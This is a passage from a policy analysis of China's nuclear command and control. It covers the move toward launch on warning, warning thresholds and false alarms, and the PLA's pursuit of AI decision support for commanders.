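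As far as outsiders know, China also had no rules for such a machine to follow. An automatic system needs instructions on when to fire, such as how many explosions to wait for and how long the capital must be silent. A government that has pre-delegated authority to its officers has already had to settle questions like these, and engineers could turn its answers into software. To automate the decision, China's leaders would have had to give programmers an authority that they had withheld from generals.

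Chinese leaders also seem to have been very worried about unauthorized use, which in the earlier example could favour keeping control at a vulnerable centre over delegating it to a machine. Their choices would also make sense if they thought a nuclear attack was unlikely. The evidence about storage and command shows what the leaders chose, but not which of these beliefs led them to it.

Storing warheads separately from missiles also created a practical obstacle to automatic launch. If a machine had issued a launch order in peacetime, the missiles would have had no warheads on them. Leaders would first have had to raise the alert, and crews would then have had to move the warheads and fit them. An automatic launch system could therefore have worked only in a crisis, after leaders had made the first major decision, which was to raise the alert.

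### Automating the orders

The missile force was still willing to use computers. After 1973 its leaders decided to build what they called an automated command system, which they intended to extend to the rest of the PLA. "Automated" here means that computers carry orders and information, not that they decide when to fire. A research institute first had to deal with unreliable machines and find a way to enter Chinese characters. During a test launch in October 1985, a Chinese-language microcomputer transmitted the commander's spoken instructions to the people who had to carry them out.

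The force had installed the system in all its units by about 1998. Commanders far from a launch site could now follow the preparations by live video and audio and issue orders, using intelligence, maps and weather data. By 2014, according to Cunningham, brigade headquarters kept this command network separate from their office network and the internet.

China automated the transmit step and improved the information available to headquarters, while its leaders kept the authorize step for themselves. This fits both the centralization argument and the control argument. The vulnerability argument fits less well, because China had few missiles and a strong enemy, yet nothing in the record suggests that it automated its launch procedures. But this is a weak test because China lacked early-warning satellites.

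### If the leadership is killed or cut off

If only a few people can order retaliation, an enemy has a reason to kill them or cut their communications before they can act. Strategists call such an attack decapitation. China has prepared for it mainly by making its communications harder to destroy. Its missile force can use radio, ordinary cable, fibre-optic cable and satellites, and it has reserve and rear command posts. If an attack destroyed a missile base, headquarters could contact the base's units directly. As a last resort, officers could carry the order to a missile unit in person.

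Cunningham cites Chinese media reports from 2014 of exercises in which communications troops set up telephone, video and command networks in the field within 30 minutes and switched between links to get around jamming. Other troops lived in underground shelters with rationed food and water, presumably to practise surviving a nuclear attack. But some units put off exercises until they had their best people available or good weather, so successful drills may make the system look more dependable than it would be in war.

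An enemy could also cut the links unintentionally. American strikes on China's conventional missiles might damage command equipment that nuclear units share, and China may use the same low-frequency radio stations to contact both its attack submarines and its missile submarines. Cunningham thinks the conventional and nuclear networks on land have become more separate over time, but this is hard to confirm from open sources.

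These preparations help an order reach the missiles, but they are useless if nobody is left to give it. In 1969 Lin dispersed China's leaders around the country, which would have made it harder to kill them all at once. Cunningham found no evidence that leaders have authorized any subordinate to retaliate if the leaders die. Secret instructions could exist, but they would lose much of their deterrent value if kept secret, because an enemy unaware of them might still expect killing the leaders to prevent retaliation.

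The earlier calculation shows how strong the pressure to make such an arrangement could be. With a vague warning, the machine's advantage over the vulnerable centre was fairly small. If instruments had instead registered nuclear explosions on Chinese soil, the chance that the attack was real might be 95% rather than 5%. With the other invented figures unchanged, the expected loss is about 38 with the vulnerable centre in charge, about 10 with either trusted or distrusted officers, and about 5 with the machine. The machine's advantage grows because, once the attack is almost certainly real, the danger of a wrongful launch matters much less than the danger that nobody will respond.

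A no-first-use pledge would still allow leaders to authorize an officer or a machine to retaliate after nuclear explosions and a complete loss of contact with the leadership. But leaders would have to set this up in advance, so an officer could misuse the authority while they were still alive, and a machine could mistake broken communications for a dead leadership. China's leaders appear to have judged that danger worse than the risk of decapitation.

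Submarines make that choice harder to sustain. Once a submarine is at sea, a liaison officer cannot bring it orders and its crew cannot collect warheads from a mountain in Shaanxi. Submarines sent out without warheads cannot retaliate, but arming them means giving up the separation that protects China's land-based warheads. The PLA has studied extremely low-frequency radio, aircraft and satellites as additional ways to communicate with submarines. If these links might fail, leaders would have to decide in advance what a crew should do if it loses contact, and Cunningham suggests that they may consider pre-delegation.

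### Pledge, party and small arsenal

No first use, party control and a small arsenal developed together in China, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the low alert. The pledge best explains why the force trained only for retaliation and wanted instruments to confirm a nuclear attack. It does not explain why the warheads were stored in a mountain, since a state can pledge no first use and still keep its forces on high alert. Some PLA publications have discussed adopting launch on warning, and Chinese strategists disagree about whether that would be consistent with the pledge.

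Party control explains the direct chain of command, the central warhead depot and the apparent lack of pre-delegation better than the no-first-use pledge does. Chinese leaders have also tended to keep strict control over non-nuclear strategic weapons, which the pledge does not cover. The practice therefore seems broader than nuclear policy, and leaders might well have kept it without the pledge. However, party control does not by itself require a slow response. Leaders could keep the decision to themselves and still demand equipment that would let them fire within minutes.

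The small arsenal made central control practical, since one depot could serve the whole force and officers might realistically deliver orders by hand. It also meant that China gave up little by pledging no first use, because it had little ability to gain anything by striking first. But a small force is easier to destroy, which gave leaders a reason to want faster warning and a quicker response. If size had been the decisive factor, they might have accepted more risk of unauthorized use to protect the few missiles they had. They apparently did not, which is the best evidence that party control had an effect of its own.

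The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads around 2020 to a little over 600 in 2024, according to Andrew Erickson's website (2025). A larger force could make China more confident that some missiles would survive an attack, and so reduce the pressure to respond quickly. Yet there are signs that the Rocket Force now values speed more than it once did. The Jamestown Foundation's *experts indicate evolving safeguards for early warning counterstrike posture* cites official praise in 2025 for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command.

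## China's shift towards launch on warning

"Early warning counterstrike" is the Chinese military term for much the same thing as launch on warning. China's government does not acknowledge any such plan, which would depart from its older practice of keeping warheads in storage and waiting for an attack to land before retaliating. Outsiders infer the plan from China's military textbooks, new sensors and silo-based missiles.

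### Textbooks, sensors and silos

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, by scholars at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, gives the plainest description of launch on warning. It says China could launch a rapid counterattack once it had confirmed that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles, but before they exploded. Cheng's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2025), a study for the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, cites this passage alongside papers from the Rocket Force University of Engineering, where researchers have written about the subject since at least 2016. In 2019, some of them called early warning counterstrike an effective way to strengthen deterrence.

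The 2020 edition omits the passage, though it still calls for missiles on relatively high alert that can launch soon after an order. Cheng infers that China wants to be able to launch quickly without committing itself to fire before the enemy's warheads explode. But the omission may only reflect a change of authors, since the Jamestown Foundation lists the National Defense University, rather than the Academy, as publisher of the 2020 book. Cheng acknowledges that textbooks are an uncertain guide to what Xi Jinping has decided.

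China's warning satellites and radars are better evidence. China seems to have put warning satellites into orbit sooner than Cunningham expected in 2019. Cheng counts three satellites that probably watch for missile launches, although China describes them as communications satellites. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists two more, launched in 2024 and early 2025. China also has large radars that can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away, at no fewer than five sites from Xinjiang in the west to Heilongjiang in the north-east.

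According to the same report, China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos in its three new missile fields. A year earlier, the Pentagon had reported only that China had loaded "at least some" of them. The fields have room for up to 320 missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that helped reveal them in 2021. In December 2024, the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as an early warning counterstrike would require.

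Kristensen (2026) estimates that China had about 34 warheads on its missiles in January 2026, possibly including some on submarines, and kept most of the others in storage. If so, most of the missiles in silos had no warheads and could not have been used in a nuclear launch that day. Kristensen considers the figure very uncertain, partly because it relies on what American officials say in private. But it suggests that China could launch at most a small part of its force on warning from a normal peacetime posture.

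### Explanations for the build-up

Other estimates of China's whole arsenal are close to the Pentagon's. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 600 warheads, and *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts it at 620, up from about 290 in 2019. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, even though production slowed in 2024.

Some American officials see the nuclear build-up as a bid for parity with the United States, or for the means to coerce China's neighbours. Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, argues that China is applying its old strategy to a new adversary. By the 1980s China could retaliate against Soviet cities. It judged this sufficient and stopped expanding its arsenal, although it had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 China's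 leaders came to see the United States as the main threat. They worried that American weapons could destroy Chinese missiles on the ground and that missile defences could intercept any that survived.

In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) puts more weight on the two countries' misperceptions of each other than on deliberate design. In earlier work that Cheng cites, Zhao argued that Xi's increasingly closed and loyal circle had weakened expert debate about nuclear weapons, which made rapid expansion easier. Cheng concludes that China probably still adheres to no first use and does not aim for parity, but is changing its alert posture and taking more interest in low-yield weapons for a regional war.

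These explanations differ more about what Chinese leaders want than about how quickly they would have to act. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that the sensors and the chain of command are better evidence of the change in doctrine than the warhead count. That seems right for the question of delegation. A missile on a truck can be hidden and held back, but an enemy knows where every silo is, so a missile inside one may have to be launched before the attack lands. The number of silos alone gives some protection, because an attacker might have to use warheads on empty ones. Even so, the US Department of Defense thinks China very likely intends the loaded silos for early warning counterstrike.

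### Whether no first use still holds

China's defence ministry repeated its no-first-use pledge in June 2026, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). Whether launching on warning would break the pledge depends on what counts as first use. By the 2013 textbook's definition, a country that fires after the enemy has launched has not fired first. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, has said that launch on warning would violate no first use and that all nuclear states should abandon the practice.

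The textbook's interpretation relies on China knowing that the missiles are real and nuclear. A false alarm is the obvious danger, but a real one could also mislead, because a sensor may detect a missile without identifying its warhead. Cheng lists mistaking a conventional attack for a nuclear one among the risks of the new posture. If China responded to conventional missiles with nuclear ones, it would break the pledge under either interpretation. Fu's position avoids this problem but requires China to accept losing whatever missiles the first strike destroys.

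Analysts also disagree about whether China is preparing to abandon its no-first-use pledge altogether. Cheng checks five possible signs and finds two: China has fitted more warheads to missiles, and some units spend time on higher alert. But exercises do not appear to rehearse first use, official statements still include the pledge, and only a minority of Chinese writers want to drop it. The two changes are weak evidence, because a country that only wanted to retaliate faster would make them too.

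Older doctrine also left some room for exceptions to no first use. A 2004 textbook for the missile force recommends nuclear threats in response to conventional attacks on nuclear facilities or major cities, or to a danger to the regime, while affirming the pledge. Gregory Kulacki, who studies Chinese nuclear policy, suggests that these threats could be a bluff to deter conventional attacks. The evidence supports Cheng's conclusion that the pledge still guides Chinese policy, but China might abandon it if the state's existence were threatened. Launch on warning also creates a new way for China to break the pledge by mistake.

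### One warning, minute by minute

Under the older system, leaders might have taken hours to decide, but launch on warning gives them only the incoming missile's flight time, minus the time that sensors and launch crews need.

The table follows an American missile that travels 11,000 km to China. It combines US Department of Defense figures for China's satellites with three assumptions: a 30-minute flight, as for a Russian missile aimed at the United States; a radar range of 3,000 km; and five minutes to transmit a launch order and fire.

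| Minutes after launch | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A satellite detects the launch | US Department of Defense |
| 3 to 4 | A command centre receives the alert | US Department of Defense |
| 22 | Radar detects the missile | Calculated from its average speed |
| 25 | Last moment to order a launch | Assumes five minutes to transmit and fire |
| 30 | The warhead lands | Assumed flight time |

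The missile averages about 6 km a second, so the radar would first detect it about eight minutes before impact. If leaders wait for radar confirmation, they have about three minutes to decide, close to the "couple of minutes of deliberation" that Kristensen has estimated, according to Cheng. Relying on the satellites alone would give them about 21 minutes. A radar range of 5,000 km would extend the three minutes to almost nine. A missile from a nearby submarine might land after 15 minutes, leaving about six minutes between the satellite alert and the last moment to order a launch.

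Faster computers would not save much of this time. The satellite alert already arrives within four minutes, and software cannot make the missile come within radar range any sooner. AI could save more time by making the satellite data convincing enough for leaders to decide without waiting for the radar. The pressure to automate therefore falls mainly on the identify and assess steps. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise concludes that moving toward launch on warning gives China more reason to use AI to process warning data.

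At the authorize step, by contrast, Cheng expects Xi to be reluctant to pre-delegate nuclear authority, given Xi's centralization of power and doubts about the PLA's reliability. The Jamestown Foundation also considers automated retaliation unlikely. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) cites a study for a US Air Force research institute that predicts nuclear orders will go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands. This would save time without delegating the decision.

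An anti-corruption campaign removed two commanders of China's Rocket Force and several other senior officers, and in 2023 Xi brought in replacements from the navy and air force. The US Department of Defense interprets this as a preference for loyal outsiders. Xi responded to his distrust of these officers by appointing others, and there is no sign that it led him to give a machine authority to launch missiles.

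But keeping the decision may not give Xi much control over it. A leader with three minutes can do little more than accept or reject the assessment on the screen. Mistakes could also have worse consequences than before, because storing warheads separately no longer prevents the mistaken launch of any missile that now carries one.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system reports an attack when a signal crosses a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more real attacks but produces more false alarms. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman 2018) reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on military AI and autonomy. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the review found that Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with preventing missed attacks.

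The vulnerability argument would predict this of a country with a small force. An example with invented numbers shows how the fear would affect the threshold. Suppose software gives every suspicious event a score. Harmless events, such as space launches or sunlight reflected off clouds, average 0, and real attacks average 4. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The losses are lowest if the system reports an attack whenever

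P(score | attack) / P(score | harmless) > (1 − q)·A / (q·F)

The left side is how much more likely the score would be in an attack than in a harmless event. On the right, q is the chance that an event is an attack, A is the loss from a false alarm and F is the loss from missing an attack. In this example, q is one in a million and the system examines 1,000 harmless events a year.

| Threshold score | Attacks missed | False alarms | Best choice if missing an attack is worse than a false alarm by a factor of |
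|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | One in about 32 years | About 335 |
| 3 | 16% | 1.3 a year | About 18,000 |
| 2 | 2% | 23 a year | About 1,000,000 |

A planner who mainly fears missed attacks will choose a lower threshold. How low it should be depends on how much harm a false alarm would do, which depends on how leaders would respond. If they plan to ride out an attack, a false alarm might cause only a few frightening minutes, and 23 a year could be tolerable. If they plan to launch on warning, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. A is then almost as large as F, and even a threshold of 4 is too low. The preference that Saalman described in 2018, before China built the new silos, would therefore be much more dangerous under the new posture than the old one.

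Saalman's review is better evidence about researchers than about leaders, because its sources came largely from universities and weapons institutes, where an engineer working on a sensor would naturally want it to detect more. The review need not contradict Cunningham's finding that China's leaders accepted a greater risk of failing to retaliate in order to keep strict control, since that finding concerns misuse by people and Saalman's evidence concerns errors by sensors. Chinese leaders might fear disobedient officers most, missed attacks next and false alarms least, which is the ranking that would make reliance on machines look most attractive.

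### Safeguards against false alarms

Chinese experts have since paid more attention to false alarms. In 2021 a writer in the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers all put their nuclear forces on higher readiness. The Jamestown Foundation interprets this as indirect criticism of China's own plans.

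Most of the specific proposals for reducing false alarms are technical. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms from infrared satellites and how to suppress them, and another group proposed combining several radar scans before reporting a target. The Jamestown Foundation found little discussion of political rules that could slow the response. Chinese leaders may want fewer false alarms but be unwilling to accept a slower response.

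The best-known American safeguard is dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack. China now has the equipment for such a rule, but the Jamestown Foundation thinks it probably has not adopted one. In the timeline above, the rule would use up about 18 of the leaders' 21 minutes. Chinese researchers have shown more interest in data fusion, in which software combines measurements from several sensors into a single assessment.

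Fusion can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. In the example, requiring two independent sensors to each give a score above 2 would miss about 4.5% of attacks and produce a false alarm about every two years. If software instead added the two scores and used a threshold that missed the same share of attacks, there would be a false alarm about every 27 years.

That advantage disappears if the sensors' errors are related. A fault in the shared software, or false data from a hacker, could produce a confident but wrong assessment. Officers who saw only the combined result might not know that the satellite had reported a missile but the radar had detected nothing. Under dual phenomenology, they would know that the sensors disagreed and would have a reason to wait.

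China could use both methods. The software could keep a separate assessment for each sensor and offer the fused result only as advice. The Jamestown Foundation found few signs of this in Chinese journals but acknowledges that the subject's sensitivity makes a confident judgement difficult. The real rules for launching nuclear weapons would almost certainly be secret.

### Chinese writing on AI in nuclear command

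Chinese experts disagree about whether AI would make nuclear decisions safer. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarizes, two scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries do not trust one another. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgements less likely. According to China Brief, other writers hope AI will separate real warnings from false ones and so give leaders more time. Some also foresee generative AI suggesting responses to commanders, which would extend its role to the propose step.

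Other Chinese writers share the common worry that training data is scarce, and add that an enemy could corrupt it or plant a deepfake of a military leader where another country's intelligence service would find it. Lu Chuanying, an expert on cyber governance, worries that leaders might doubt an opaque system's decisions in an emergency. A leader who could not see how the software had reached its conclusion might ignore its warning of a real attack, which is the reverse of automation bias.

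Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology say that AI could speed up cyberattacks on nuclear systems, and that a country would have little time to identify the attacker, especially if it planned to launch on warning. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

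Chinese researchers also warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles more quickly. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times article of 23 November 2026, for which Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two of the researchers, from the Academy of Military Science, wrote that the United States could shorten its decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

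That figure is a prediction about American decisions. It does not measure how long Chinese leaders would have, and it is unrelated to the 90 seconds in which Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a launch. A faster American decision would matter most to China's mobile missiles, because launchers would have less time to move after a sensor finds them and before a weapon arrives.

Some Chinese experts doubt that AI will make the missiles so easy to destroy. According to China Brief, they argue that drones with conventional explosives can do little damage to hardened silos, and that drones would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. The Tsinghua scholars, who took the threat more seriously, suggested strengthening silos, attacking the enemy's sensors and deceiving its software. All three would help missiles survive without requiring China to launch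 on warning.

If China's leaders share the researchers' fears, they have a reason to want faster warning as well as better protection. But Zhao doubts that nuclear experts have much influence on decisions under Xi. Published studies also do not show what the PLA has installed. Saalman's survey of technical, media and industry reports lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that use AI for situational awareness and decision-making. Official information is much scarcer, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that published the survey, says the extent of AI in nuclear command systems is increasingly uncertain.

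## AI decision support in China's conventional command

Xi Jinping can reserve the nuclear decision for a handful of people, partly because they may never have to make it. A conventional war over Taiwan, by contrast, would involve thousands of decisions a day about which ships to track and which targets to strike, and officers far below the Central Military Commission would have to make most of them. Those officers already share their authority with the party, and China's military press has complained for years about their judgement. Both facts affect what the PLA wants from AI.

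### Commanders, commissars and committees

Under the chairman responsibility system, the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the final say on all its work. The rule dates from the 1982 constitution, but Xi has enforced it much more strictly than his predecessor, Hu Jintao, whose vice-chairmen ran much of the army's business.

Each brigade or larger unit has a commander and a political commissar of equal standing. The commander runs operations, while the commissar handles party work, discipline and morale and strongly influences promotions. Both sit on the unit's party committee, which makes major decisions collectively. Battalions and companies have junior political officers and smaller party bodies. In an emergency, a commander may act first and report to the committee afterwards.

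Critics often say this system slows decisions and undermines military professionalism. Yuhan Lim, a Singaporean army officer, acknowledges these criticisms in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026) but thinks a well-designed version could tie operations more closely to political goals.

The PLA has also criticized its own commanders. Since about 2015, its media have used the slogan "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, decide on a course of action, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. The slogan refers only to "some" commanders, and editors use it to urge harder training, so it does not show how common the problem is. But China last fought a major war in 1979, and few serving officers have combat experience. The National Guard Association of the United States quotes a 2023 Pentagon report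 that found "genuine anxieties" among Chinese leaders about the PLA's ability to conduct joint operations.

Software might help a weak officer judge a situation or choose a plan. It is less likely to help with unexpected events, because engineers have little data on them.

### The argument over mission command

Some PLA researchers favour a different remedy, mission command, which gives junior officers more freedom. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of this debate for RAND, an American research organization. The PLA researchers argue that new technology and large volumes of battlefield data will overload commanders, so lower levels should make more of the decisions. This conflicts with the party's strong preference for central command, and RAND expects the PLA to adopt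 mission command unevenly and incompletely.

RAND describes three possible futures:

- The party trusts its officers enough to adopt mission command fully. The PLA decides faster and copes better with attacks on its headquarters, which might make China's leaders more willing to use force.
- Senior leaders accept the idea, but mid-level commanders do not trust their juniors. Some units perform well and others exceed their authority, which could cause crises that nobody in Beijing intended. Senior commanders make more use of "skip-echelon command", in which they bypass the headquarters between themselves and a unit.
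- Political control remains the priority, and decisions stay slow and inflexible.

RAND expects that even if the party fully embraced mission command, friction between party and military authority would slow decisions. Micromanagement could leave front-line units with only nominal autonomy.

The Association of the US Army's *Paper: Chinese Army's Rigidity Inhibits Mission Command* summarizes a more sceptical argument, also published by the association, that the PLA's structure rules out mission command entirely. That may be too strong. According to Military Times (2025), RAND researchers point to experiments among special forces and on ships in distant waters. Headquarters would find these units hard to direct closely in any case.

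Information overload gives the party a reason to trust junior officers, but also a reason to want AI, because software could process the extra information at headquarters and keep authority there. Such software is even more useful under skip-echelon command, because a senior commander who bypasses a brigade headquarters loses its staff work.

### What PLA Daily tells its readers

The PLA has repeatedly promised in print that AI will not replace commanders. Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, measured how often its official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, makes this promise. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to narrow them to about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. Lim then searched for phrases that give a human commander the final decision or responsibility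 for it, such as "the commander decides", and found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

Much of the increase reflects the newspaper's growing interest in AI. Articles that mention AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share asserting the commander's authority rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and the share of those asserting it rose even less. Editors kept asserting the commander's authority as they printed more about AI, which is weak evidence that anyone in the PLA became more worried about machines taking over.

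Lim notes that keyword counts show how often *PLA Daily* frames an issue in a certain way, but are not a close reading of each article. A passing mention can count as much as a long argument. The newspaper belongs to the Commission and prints nothing without authorization, so its articles show the official position, not what officers privately believe.

The writers mainly argue that only a person can bear the risk and responsibility of war. They use operational arguments well over 20 times as often as arguments about party control. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because officers who defend commanders in professional language may also be defending themselves against political interference.

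The promise of "final authority" also does not rule out autonomous weapons. *PLA Daily* writers discuss humans in, on and out of the loop as degrees of delegation, with the commander keeping the right to intervene. A commander could therefore hold final authority over an attack in which machines choose the individual targets.

At least one general, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, has publicly gone further. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Zhu wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should create optimal plans and AI should automate decision-making in real time. Zhu may have had only routine tactical choices in mind. In the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology stayed closer to the usual line,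 proposing that algorithms help commanders process information and develop plans.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA wants in practice. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then reviewed a large subset by hand and checked the Chinese originals.

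They found requests for help with almost every step of a decision to fire.

| Step | Examples of what the PLA requested |
|---|---|
| Detect | Better acoustic detection of submarines |
| Identify | Target recognition that combines satellite radar, optical images and video |
| Assess | Matching intelligence from several sources to a target's location |
| Propose | Planning help for commanders responding to major events |
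| Authorize | None described |
| Transmit | Networks that carry data between surface vessels or vehicles, aircraft and satellites |
| Execute | Software that helps missiles tell a target from its background |

Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA also sought decision support at a much higher level. It wanted software that would read news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters, and systems that would help set military objectives and allocate resources. Probasco and colleagues worry that if Chinese leaders relied on such tools to interpret foreign events, American diplomatic and military signals might no longer have their intended effect.

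The requests show little about what the PLA uses. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. None was for a major weapon system, and the data exclude classified purchases. CSET also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers, so the lack of requests in this study for software to authorize an attack is weak evidence that the PLA does not want it. The study is hard to check because the original documents are no longer online and CSET has not cited them individually.

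More recent reports are consistent with this. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) says two committees of the US House of Representatives found records in which the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run the Chinese language models DeepSeek and Qwen. Defense One (2025) describes a system from a People's Armed Police university that uses language models to help plan tasks. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, May 2026) describes a Chinese system that analyses satellite data and, according to its researchers, gets around obstacles without human help.

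These purchases are compatible with the promise in *PLA Daily*, but they show how little it covers. By the time a commander exercises final authority, software may have found the target, ranked it and drafted the attack plan. A commander who lacks the time or confidence to question that work will usually approve it.

### A test of an AI assistant for battalions

In the best-known Chinese test of such software, a team at the National University of Defense Technology built an assistant for battalion commanders. Bo Huang and colleagues published the results on 12 March 2026 in the Chinese-language journal *Command Control & Simulation*. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), the assistant combines incoming battlefield reports using large language models and shows the commander where the main dangers are and what information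 is still missing.

The team compared the assistant with five military experts in a simulated beach landing. The experts had served for an average of 12 years and had researched amphibious warfare. The English-language press widely reported two figures from the test, 43% faster decisions and more than 90% accuracy.

Press accounts disagree about what the 43% and 90% figures mean. CW Pakistan reports that the assistant let the command team act 43% faster than before, while The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders. CW Pakistan's version fits an assistant better because it compares people with and without the software, rather than a machine with people. CW Pakistan also applies the 90% figure to recalling vital data while the enemy jams communications, whereas The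 Defense Post applies it to identifying relevant information.

Even "43% faster" is ambiguous. A 43% cut in time would shorten a ten-minute decision to 5.7 minutes, while a 43% increase in speed would shorten it to 7.

Neither figure measures whether the decisions were good, and attacking four minutes sooner does not help a battalion that has chosen the wrong beach. Five experts are also a small group, and a simulation leaves out events that its designers didn't think of.

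The claim that the PLA has "deployed" the assistant needs similar caution. CW Pakistan itself reports that the team built it into a platform capable of supporting battalion operations, which could describe a trial. In January 2024, an earlier South China Morning Post story based on the same journal linked the technology company Baidu to a PLA laboratory, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the underlying paper showed no such link.

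If the assistant works as described, it could either weaken or strengthen central control. A battalion commander who can still retrieve its summaries of the latest reports under jamming is better able to act without headquarters. When communications work, the same summaries could go to a general, who could then direct the battalion in detail.

### Whether AI can make up for officers Xi distrusts

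Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul have made the best-known case that distrust drives the PLA's interest in AI. According to Lim's summary of their March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, they argue that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and so may want decision-support software to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

Events in 2026 seemed to strengthen this argument. On 24 January, China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That left only one of the six members Xi had appointed to the Commission in 2022, Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

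In August, Lim wrote that Xi could fill the vacancies at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee, and that his failure to do so suggested he was willing to tolerate them. The committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026), but he remained the Commission's only member besides Xi, which supports Lim's interpretation. The party also expelled 33 people on 29 October (Mann, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, 2026).

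Lower down, however, Xi has been appointing new people. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, although acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that by November observers had identified the new regional commanders from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing. Nobody has reported that Xi left a field command vacant because software could replace the commander.

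The timing is also a reason not to treat AI as a response to this purge. The requests that CSET studied date from 2023 and 2024, and the "five incapables" are older. China's interest in decision support is not unusual either. Probasco and colleagues compare it with the American Maven system, Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Lavender and Gospel. The purchases alone therefore cannot show that distrust is the motive.

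How useful AI decision support would be to Xi depends largely on whether he distrusts his officers' loyalty or their skill. The general argument about distrusted officers concerns disloyalty, but CSET refers to a lack of trust in officers' decision-making skills. Software that suggests a better plan might help a loyal but inexperienced commander, but it would not stop a capable one from ignoring orders. Whatever its cause, the January purge probably worsened the shortage of skill because it removed experienced generals.

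The PLA has also sought AI that might address disloyalty more directly. It requested software to screen the online activity of thousands of people, including their posts, gambling and use of tools that evade internet controls. It also requested a system to score personnel by the dangerous websites they had registered on. CSET could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians, but if they were soldiers, the PLA was seeking AI to monitor its own people as well as to advise them.

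Lim replies to Bresnick and colleagues that almost nothing in PLA writing supports substituting AI for commanders. Lim concludes that if Xi is pursuing substitution, he is imposing it on an institution whose stated position is that experienced commanders are indispensable. That would be one reason to expect substitution to fail.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, *PLA Daily* belongs to a Commission that Xi chairs, so its articles are poor evidence that Xi and the army disagree. Second, Lim's counts are evidence against replacing commanders with AI, but not against using AI to help weak officers, who may decide well by following good advice while keeping full formal authority.

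The best-supported conclusion is that the PLA wants AI partly because it doubts its officers' judgement. There is much less evidence that Xi wants machines to replace officers whose loyalty he doubts. Replacing them would also make him dependent on the engineers who build the machines, who are under suspicion too. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reports that the party has extended its discipline to elite scientists and chief weapons designers, and warns that a broad crackdown could disrupt the development of new weapons.

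### Frightened officers and agreeable machines

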